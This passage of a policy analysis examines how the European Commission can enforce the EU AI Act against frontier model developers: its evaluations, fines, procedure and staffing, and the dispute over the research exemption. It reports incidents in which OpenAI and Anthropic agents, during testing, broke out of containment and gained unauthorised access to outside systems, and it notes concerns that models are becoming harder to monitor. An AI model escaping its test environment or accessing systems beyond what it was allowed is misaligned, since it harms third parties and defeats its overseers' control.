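The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface that ordinary business customers use. The procedural rules go further, allowing the European Commission to ask for the model's parameters, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it.

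The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and might train the model to pass them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may choose scientific panel members directly, or recruit others through an open call or a procurement procedure. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the developer or any other AI company over at least the previous 12 months.

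This is a reasonable safeguard, but it could rule out many of the best candidates. Under the code, developers are supposed to hire outside evaluators before release, so the organisations with the most experience testing frontier models are likely to have worked for a developer recently. The rules require the Commission to weigh such a contract but not to reject a candidate automatically because of it, and the Commission will probably need that flexibility.

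### Orders, withdrawal and binding commitments

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" three kinds of measures, and a developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. It can ask the developer to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk; or
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Oddly, the Commission's power to request compliance does not cover Article 55. If the developer in the example had failed to write its technical documentation, the Commission could tell it to do so. If its cybersecurity were inadequate, the Commission could fine it for breaking Article 55, but would apparently have to evaluate the model before asking for specific improvements. The omission may be a drafting mistake, and the omnibus did not correct it.

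Oddly, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for better safeguards, but for removing a model from the market it requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would almost certainly expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. According to Agence Europe, Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, has said the office would restrict a model's availability only "in extreme cases".

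During a structured dialogue about these measures, the developer of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments, such as blocking the trick within two weeks and having an outside team check the fix. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make the commitments binding and close the matter. This would often be the best outcome for both sides, since the model quickly becomes safer and the developer avoids a finding that it broke the law.

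Under the procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. It can also stop a model from going on sale. Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that the Act does not contain. The Commission could answer that the Act already allows it to restrict a model.

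### How large a fine can be

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the rules;
- withholds information or supplies misleading information;
- ignores a requested measure; or
- refuses access for an evaluation.

The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × turnover and €15 million

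The fixed amount of €15 million applies up to a turnover of €500 million, where it equals 3% of turnover. Above that, the percentage applies.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The developer in the example could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. It also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that withhold information or access. This is a mistake, as the European Commission's *Article 101* page shows the same maximum for all four grounds for a fine.

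For most other breaches of the Act, fines for small firms are capped at the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount. Article 101, which covers fines for model developers, has no such relief, so a developer with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than its annual turnover. But the fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

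Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" but doesn't set an amount or specify when the Commission can impose them. The daily penalties that the omnibus introduced apply only to AI systems. If the developer in the example refused to hand over its model, the Commission could fine it for refusing but probably could not add a penalty for each day of delay.

### From preliminary findings to the court

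Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It can request an extension before the deadline passes.

The developer also receives the documents cited in the findings against it, with other firms' business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without these cuts, except for internal documents of the Commission and other authorities, but they may not pass on what they read. This matters in a small industry, where the evidence against one developer could include a competitor's test results.

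If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings. A downstream company whose complaint started them has the right to comment first. The Commission can reopen the case later, for example if the developer breaks its commitments or the model's risks change significantly.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years from the end of the breach. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027 and the Commission sent a request on 1 March 2030, it would have until 1 March 2035. Further steps could extend the deadline, but only to 1 March 2037, plus any time spent in court if the developer challenged a decision.

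The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a developer takes some risk by appealing. A company facing a €600 million fine will usually think the appeal worthwhile.

### Signatories, other developers and older models

The same articles apply whether or not a developer has signed the code of practice, but developers that haven't signed can expect more questions. The European Commission also expects them to send the AI Office a report on how they intend to comply, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

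It is fair, up to a point, for the Commission to ask extra questions of developers that have not signed the code of practice, because it knows less about their methods. Using those questions to punish developers for not signing would be hard to defend, since the code is voluntary.

When it sets a fine, the Commission must also consider the commitments a company made in a code. This will probably help a signatory that tried to follow the code and fell short. But Article 101 does not say that commitments can only reduce a fine, and a company that signed the code and knowingly ignored it might get little leniency.

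Article 89 still allows the AI Office to monitor whether developers follow "approved" codes, although the omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally. This should make little difference, because the AI Office can monitor compliance with the Act in general.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission therefore cannot yet fine a developer for failing to meet Article 55 with a model released in June 2025, though it could if the model had been released that September. This exception will matter less over time for frontier developers because they replace their leading models quickly.

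### Staff and money

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office had 100 positions in May 2025, when Euronews reported that it planned to reach 140 by the end of that year.

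The safety unit is still less than half the size that the experts behind the safety chapter recommended. If 15 developers have systemic-risk models, the unit has about three people per developer to read model reports, follow up incidents and prepare evaluations. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, the think tank that worked on the code, has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

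The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had more than 150 staff when the AI Office had about 85, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act, according to the European Business Review. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the institute's initial funding at £100 million and the AI Office's at €46.5 million, citing figures from the Centre for Future Generations.

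The gap in safety work is probably wider than these figures indicate, because the AI Office also promotes AI research and innovation. At least two AI Office staff left for the British institute in 2025. The institute, however, has no law to enforce, so it can spend nearly all its time on research and testing.

The AI Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. Its tender for help with assessing systemic risks is worth €9 million, less than a tenth of the British institute's initial funding. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on AI safety and verification, as its lead scientific adviser.

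The omnibus promised the AI Office "adequate resources", which should allow it to do its work "within reasonable timeframes", according to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law. But none of the 53 posts planned alongside the omnibus were for supervising models.

### Developers outside the EU

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. The Commission can send its requests to the representative that Article 54 requires them to appoint in the EU, but the documents, the engineers and usually the model are outside the EU. If a developer has no property or income in Europe, the Commission may also have trouble collecting a fine.

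The Commission's main leverage is its control over access to the European market. This should work well against a company that earns billions from European customers, but it works much less well against a developer that publishes its model for free download, because a recall can't delete the copies people already have.

The Commission also depends heavily on what developers write down and hand over. It can punish a false answer only if it discovers that the answer is false, and it can't search a developer's offices for a missing test report. Its best checks are whistleblowers and its own evaluations. Both are less useful for a model that a company uses only internally, because few outsiders know the model exists and the extent to which the Act covers such models is disputed.

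### How long a case might take

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces directly against very large platforms. The main duties for these platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened a case against X. It later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

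The team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's safety unit. Virkkunen (2025) told Parliament in *Answer for question E-001868/25* that the Commission aimed to have 202 full-time staff working on the Digital Services Act by the end of 2025, about five times the unit's size. According to Christoph, some of these staff also had years of experience in competition cases.

The AI Office has some advantages. It supervises far fewer companies, and those that signed the code already send it detailed reports. But it may have to test a model before it can prove its case, which takes time and scarce expertise.

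If the first model cases also last two years, the Commission will often rule on a model that its developer has already replaced. A fine could still deter the developer from repeating the breach, but it would come too late to protect anyone from that model. Commitments and interim measures are much better suited to protecting people from a model while it is still in use, provided the Commission is willing to use them early.

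## The first enforcement steps, August to December 2026

The Commission's first two cases arose before it had the power to pursue them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and datasets, during security testing. The attacker was an "agent", software that uses a model to carry out a series of actions by itself. It ran on two OpenAI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept the models away from real systems.

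Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, which counts in their favour. At a briefing reported by Euronext, an official said that the companies would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The code of practice, which both companies have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. It is not public whether the companies met the deadlines, and they could argue that these don't apply to tests of unreleased models.

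### The requests of August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its enforcement powers began. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission gave the same figure on 1 September, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026), which described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

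Far fewer than 30 companies probably had to answer questions about systemic risk. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on an interview with technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while selected developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about security and safety. Other reports don't make this distinction, but it fits the law, since the copyright duties apply to all general-purpose models and the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 apply to only a few.

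Virkkunen said the AI Office had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The requests therefore did not necessarily show which developers the AI Office suspected and which had satisfied it.

At first the Commission did not name the recipients. In October Virkkunen told a group of news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She did not name the Chinese companies. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the code, so if they received requests, the AI Office may learn more about their safety work from their replies than from any other source.

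### What the AI Office wanted to know

On 9 October Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that she divided the first requests into three topics. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October she described them as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Her remarks and Nemko Digital's account of the interview give some of the detail:

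- **Security:** whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, how the developer protects its buildings and computers, and what stops people or other AI systems from stealing a model.
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get to a model, and what the developer does about their safety recommendations.
- **Monitoring of use:** how the developer keeps track of what people do with a model after its release.

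The question about breaking out goes somewhat beyond the code's security section, which deals mainly with theft, including theft by a model that copies itself. An agent can attack another company's computers while its own parameters stay where they are. The code covers that danger under the risks of cyber offence and loss of control, for which developers choose their own safeguards.

The panel had met to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, two of the chairs who led the writing of the code's safety chapter.

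According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the experts said that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models while their security and safety practices were inadequate, and that many incidents might go unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

On the day of the panel meeting, Virkkunen said that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). On that view, the Commission does not need to ask Parliament and the Council for new powers, but it does have to show that its existing powers cover what happened in July. In the interview with the news agencies, she said that companies should not market systems they consider very dangerous. This is sensible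 advice, but it would not have prevented the July incidents, which happened during testing.

### From voluntary documents to possible investigations

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, which a model developer must answer.

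*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the incidents to October, but Virkkunen's interview suggests that both companies were among those that received requests in August. Both accounts may be right if the AI Office first asked about general practices and later about the incidents.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur, in which a Commission spokesperson described the questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests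 that officials were not sure they had heard about all of them.

Safety advocates wanted the Commission to go further. The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, joined two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in writing to the EU's heads of government. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests with its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results itself. This second proposal may matter more in practice, because the AI Office cannot search a model developer's premises.

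On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc's report of 6 December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far gone no further than asking for information and was still studying the companies' answers. By then the Commission had neither announced an investigation nor found that either company had broken the law.

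### What the Act exempts

Whether the Commission has any power over the July incidents is disputed, because the models were in testing. *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, April 2025) had already listed how far the Act applies during development among the points that companies and lawyers were struggling with. The omnibus did not settle that question.

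The most important exclusion is Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models from the Act "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the article in a summary of its work on models that companies use internally. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as inno3's *Open source and AI* notes.

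Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption is unlikely to help OpenAI or Anthropic much, because they develop models to sell access to them.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

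The Act's wording strongly supports this argument. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available commercially in the EU. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use, for its intended purpose. A developer whose agent escapes has done neither. The Act also defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company that has not released a model is arguably not yet its provider and has no duties under Article 55.

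The exemption has an exception, but it probably doesn't help the Commission. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that testing "in real-world conditions" is not exempt, and that the line between laboratory work and real-world testing is often blurred. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulated environment, carried out to gather data. That definition fits a deliberate trial, such as a car maker testing a driving system on public roads, much better than a test that was meant to stay isolated.

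Academic work on the research exemption doesn't settle the matter either. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers may be liable under the Act when they publish their work on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The exemption is therefore narrower than many researchers assume, but this argument depends on publication and doesn't apply to a model that has never left the company.

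### The Commission's arguments

The Commission does not claim a general power to enforce the Act during testing. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an official told Euronews anonymously. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

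The comparison makes sense as policy, because an escaped model does the same harm whether or not it was on sale. It is weaker as law, because the test under Article 2(8) is whether the model had been placed on the market, regardless of its effect there. The effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but that definition does not by itself determine when the duties begin.

This argument could also lead to different outcomes for OpenAI and Anthropic. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews. There has been no comparable public report about the three organisations that Anthropic's models reached, which may be why the Commission keeps asking where the EU was affected. If none of the three had any connection to Europe, the Commission could have a case against OpenAI but not Anthropic, even if Anthropic's precautions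 were just as poor.

A better argument starts from Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks whether these arise from a model's development, its release or its use. The word "development" would have little effect if nothing before release could count. An introductory recital also says that developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". People familiar with the Commission's plans seemed to make a version of this argument when they told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

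The notification rule also supports the view that the Act's rules for models apply before release, because the European Commission expects developers to notify it while a model is still in development. Legislators evidently wanted at least part of the chapter on models to apply at that stage. Companies can answer that the notification rule is a specific exception, and that legislators would have written other exceptions explicitly if they had wanted them.

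Article 55 and the exemption can be reconciled if a developer becomes answerable for a model's development when it releases the model. Until then it may test as it likes, but after that it must be able to show that it assessed the risks that arose during development, including any escape. This reading gives both provisions an effect, but it would not help against a company that develops a dangerous model but never releases it.

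The Commission might avoid most of the dispute if the models had already been released. Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before a model reaches the market, so it does not cover further tests of a model that Europeans can already use. The Commission's guidelines narrow the exemption considerably, because they treat everything a developer builds on one main training run as the same model. If OpenAI had released a chatbot model in March and was testing an improved version from the same run in July, the Commission could say that the model had been on the market for four months.

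OpenAI and Anthropic would have an obvious reply to the Commission's argument if the tested models came from new training runs. The guidelines also don't bind the courts, and a developer could argue that an experimental version with new abilities is a different product from the one it sells. But the Commission's argument depends mostly on technical records that the AI Office can demand, so it is probably the Commission's safest route.

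### What each outcome would establish

The readings differ most clearly in the case where a new model that no customer has used escapes during a test and damages the systems of a company in Germany. The table shows whether Article 55 would cover the developer's precautions, depending on what happened and on whether the developer later released the model in the EU.

| Reading of the Act | Poor precautions, but no escape and no release | Escape, but no release | Escape, then release |
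|---|---|---|---|
| The exemption covers all testing before release | No | No | No, only the risks that remain at release |
| The developer answers for development once it releases the model | No | No | Yes |
| An escape that affects the EU ends the exemption | No | Yes | Yes |
| The duties apply from the start of training | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the exemption covers all testing, the AI Office's authority over a frontier model will begin on release day. That could leave a long gap, since OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Companies' commitments under the code on unreleased models would remain, but the Commission could hardly fine a company for breaking them. Euronews reported in July that the AI Office planned for specialist evaluators to assess the most advanced models before they reach the EU market. Under that reading of the exemption, the office would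 need the developers' consent for much of this work.

A ruling that developers are accountable for how they developed a model once they release it would give them a strong reason to keep records of their tests and investigate every escape. It might also lead some of them to release their riskiest models only outside the EU, or not at all, while continuing to use them internally.

A ruling that accepted the Commission's comparison with laboratories would hold developers responsible for containing their models, but only after containment had failed. Whether a developer had broken the law could then depend on whose computers its model happened to attack. This would be an odd basis for safety rules, but it would be better for victims than if developers had no responsibility at all.

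Under the widest reading, the duties apply from the start of training. This reading is the closest to the Commission's guidelines and the most useful for safety, because the AI Office could act before anyone was harmed, but it is also the hardest to defend in court. Even Apollo Research, which has a professional interest in the risks of unreleased models, reads Article 2(8) as exempting training and experiments that come before any deployment. It counts a company's own use of a finished model as deployment, but acknowledges that the Act is unclear about general-purpose models that companies use only internally.

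On balance, the companies' argument is stronger for models they never release, and the Commission's is stronger for models they had already released or released afterwards. The outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore depend more on the release history of the models involved than on legal theory.

The dispute does not affect most of the August questions. The AI Office has firm legal grounds to ask how a developer protects, tests and monitors models already on sale in the EU, whatever the status of unreleased ones. Christoph argues that the office's choices in its first months will shape whether developers treat the code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture.

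The two cases might also end without answering the legal question. If the companies offered to improve their test environments and the Commission made those commitments binding, victims of a future escape would be better protected, but other developers would still not know whether the law covers their own tests. Only the Court of Justice can settle that, and a case would reach it only if a company challenged one of the Commission's decisions or a national court referred the question.

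## How far the rules change what frontier developers do

Changes that the EU rules caused are hard to identify. Developers can change how they work long before a court rules on Article 55, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to Europe. Several published safety policies before the Act became law, and California now has its own law covering many of the same companies.

Supporters of the Act also hoped it would influence companies outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". Companies don't want to lose access to the large EU market and often find it simpler to follow one set of rules everywhere. As *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises the theory, they therefore adopt European rules even where these have no legal force. Other governments may then copy the rules.

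Some of the Article 55 duties should spread easily beyond Europe. A developer usually trains a model once for the whole world, so if EU law makes it test whether the model could help build a biological weapon, American users get a tested model too. The same is true of protecting the model from theft. But a company can limit a filter to European users, or not offer the product in Europe.

A change at a frontier developer would be good evidence of a Brussels effect if it came after the EU rule, matched something only that rule requires, and applied outside Europe. Changes in testing or release decisions would be stronger evidence than changes in documents.

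One recent example meets all of these conditions, but it comes from another part of the Act. Since August 2026, Anthropic has put machine-readable marks on text and images from Claude for users everywhere, after signing the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. The evidence is much less clear for the systemic-risk rules.

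### What the companies were already doing

Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for regulation around the world. Much of the influence therefore ran from companies to legislators. For example, the code's risk tiers closely resemble the "capability thresholds" that most of the companies already used.

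*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, by researchers at Oxford, compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies to check how much of the code was new. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages don't prove that the companies did everything the measures ask, but they do mean that a company with a safety framework in 2026 did not necessarily write it because of the EU.

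Harmful manipulation is a better test of the code's influence than risks that California's law also covers. It is one of four risks that the code requires companies to address, and California's law does not cover it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, out of 12 companies, included manipulation or persuasion in their frameworks. If other companies added it later, the code is the most likely reason.

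### Which frameworks changed

In December 2025, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a legal compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. Anthropic said at the time that the framework covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's description of the framework also included harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy, which Anthropic says reflects what it considers best practice, still has no threshold for harmful manipulation.

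However, the timing of the original document suggests that California's law prompted it. Anthropic released it 13 days before the law took effect, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as a response to the law. Anthropic also said that much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years.

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its safety framework under California law and the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU code. It covers the code's four mandatory risks, whereas OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

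Much of the content predates the document. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gave novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. The new Tier 2 has almost the same wording. OpenAI seems to have fitted its existing thresholds into the structure the code requires.

The part on manipulation is new and also the least developed. OpenAI has published three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach there "exploratory" and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release. Monitoring is a reasonable way to catch an influence campaign, but signatories promised to define measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify. The full version that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may go further.

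The code also seems to have changed who is responsible within OpenAI. OpenAI Ireland is the legal provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU, and the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This gives the Commission an EU-based company to enforce the rules against, though presumably the engineers are still in the United States and most decisions are still made there.

Google DeepMind revised its existing framework rather than writing a separate compliance document. It did so in September 2025, two months after the final code, and again in April 2026. The September version added manipulation as a risk, and Google DeepMind (2025) said that this version described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", a step the code also requires. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers risks from "high-impact capabilities", a term used in the Act. It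 also has a security level designed to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary. The code's minimum security standard is designed to protect against much the same attackers.

Together, the details make it likely that Google DeepMind was following the code, though no single one proves it. The company put them in its general framework, which is closer to a Brussels effect than putting them in a document written only for regulators would be.

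xAI shows the change most openly. In the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) said that it complied with California's law. In a footnote to the 30 June 2026 version, xAI (2026) cited the code's Safety and Security chapter, the only chapter it signed.

xAI's practice does not seem to have kept pace. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June, moved xAI down from fourth to seventh place. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about release. The new framework came out after they had finished collecting evidence, so it could have added such a procedure on paper.

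Meta refused to sign the code but has since published a fuller safety framework. Its July 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while the new one has provisions on loss of control. Meta also rose from sixth to fourth in the index. Mistral signed the code but has no published safety framework, and it came last in the index.

Signing the code is therefore a poor guide to how much a company has done publicly. Meta must comply with Article 55 and California's law whether or not it signs, which may explain its progress. Mistral may have sent the AI Office an unpublished framework, or may have no model above the 10^25 threshold. But if it has such a model and no framework, signing has had little effect on what it does.

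### Low scores, and weaker promises to pause

SaferAI, which helped draft the code, scored the frameworks of 12 companies in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are stricter than the code in places but cover similar topics, including risk tiers, safeguards and who makes decisions.

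Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have improved a good deal by adopting each other's practices.

Some of the lowest scores were on central demands of the code. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often qualified their commitments with phrases such as "may consider".

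These scores measure what companies promise in public, not what they do, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a brief framework. SaferAI also has a financial interest in strict standards, but its findings agree with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), whose reviewers judged that companies' safety practices fell short of the EU code.

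By summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute saw some improvement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the reviewers found that some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These changes are probably the best evidence of the rules' limits, because stopping development or release is the most expensive thing a safety framework can require. The code does little to prevent such changes, because signatories set their own risk limits. GovAI partly defends Anthropic's change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a promise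 the company would not keep.

### Model reports and outside testing

Detailed model reports are probably the largest practical change. Before the code, a developer chose what to tell the public in a "system card", a document describing a new model and its test results. Signatories must now also justify the release to the AI Office in a model report. OpenAI says it documents its assessments in these reports and decides every six months whether to update those on its most capable models.

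Developers don't have to publish the reports, so outsiders can't tell how complete they are or whether writing one has ever changed a release decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standard audits.

The EU's effect on outside testing is harder to see. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, which is weaker than the code's requirement that qualified evaluators normally test a model before release. OpenAI does more than this wording suggests, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked it first for risk assessment partly because of its outside testing.

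OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with outside testers before the EU's code of practice existed. Anthropic names the British and American government institutes and METR as its evaluators, and OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) mentions the same two institutes. Neither company names an EU body. The code may still stop them from abandoning outside tests when they are in a hurry.

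### Chinese open-weight developers

There is little sign that the rules have changed Chinese companies' behaviour. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which all release models for free download, have not signed the code. None had published a safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers attributed the companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, which includes binding rules on labelling content and reporting incidents.

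Some of their models may not be subject to Article 55 at all. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

One Chinese model competed with the best American ones when it came out, though its training compute was a third of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission could designate such a model individually, and newer Chinese models may well be above the threshold.

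The Brussels effect also depends on companies having something to lose in Europe, and developers that give their models away may have little to lose there. Several Chinese companies received information requests in August 2026, and their answers will be the first real test of whether they accept the AI Office's authority.

### Models withheld from Europe

The best-known delays of AI products in Europe had causes other than the AI Act's systemic-risk rules. In June 2024 Apple said it was holding back AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. A month later Meta said it would not release an image-processing model in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main difficulty was with using Europeans' personal data for training. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and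 in the EU about two months later.

All of these decisions came before Article 55 applied. Since then, no frontier developer appears to have publicly given the article as a reason for withholding a model. This is to be expected if direct compliance costs little compared with the value of the market. But companies don't always explain their launch dates, and a short delay for legal checks could easily go unnoticed.

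European customers can lose access to a frontier model because of American security policy, whatever the EU's rules require. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos system with added safeguards. Within days, the Future of Life Institute reports, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order the company to suspend the model on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

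European authorities also have less access to the strongest models than their American and British counterparts. The Commission gained the power to demand access only in August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Since May 2026, OpenAI has worked with EU and national cyber agencies to give them its most advanced cyber models. This helps the agencies find weaknesses in European networks, but it is not the same as letting the AI Office test a model before release and question the developer's conclusions.

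### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers many of the same companies as Article 55 but relies more on public disclosure and less on supervision than Article 55 does.

| Subject | EU rules and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size of company | No minimum | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
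| Safety framework | Full version to the AI Office; at most a summary for the public | Published, with limited redactions |
| First report of an incident | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
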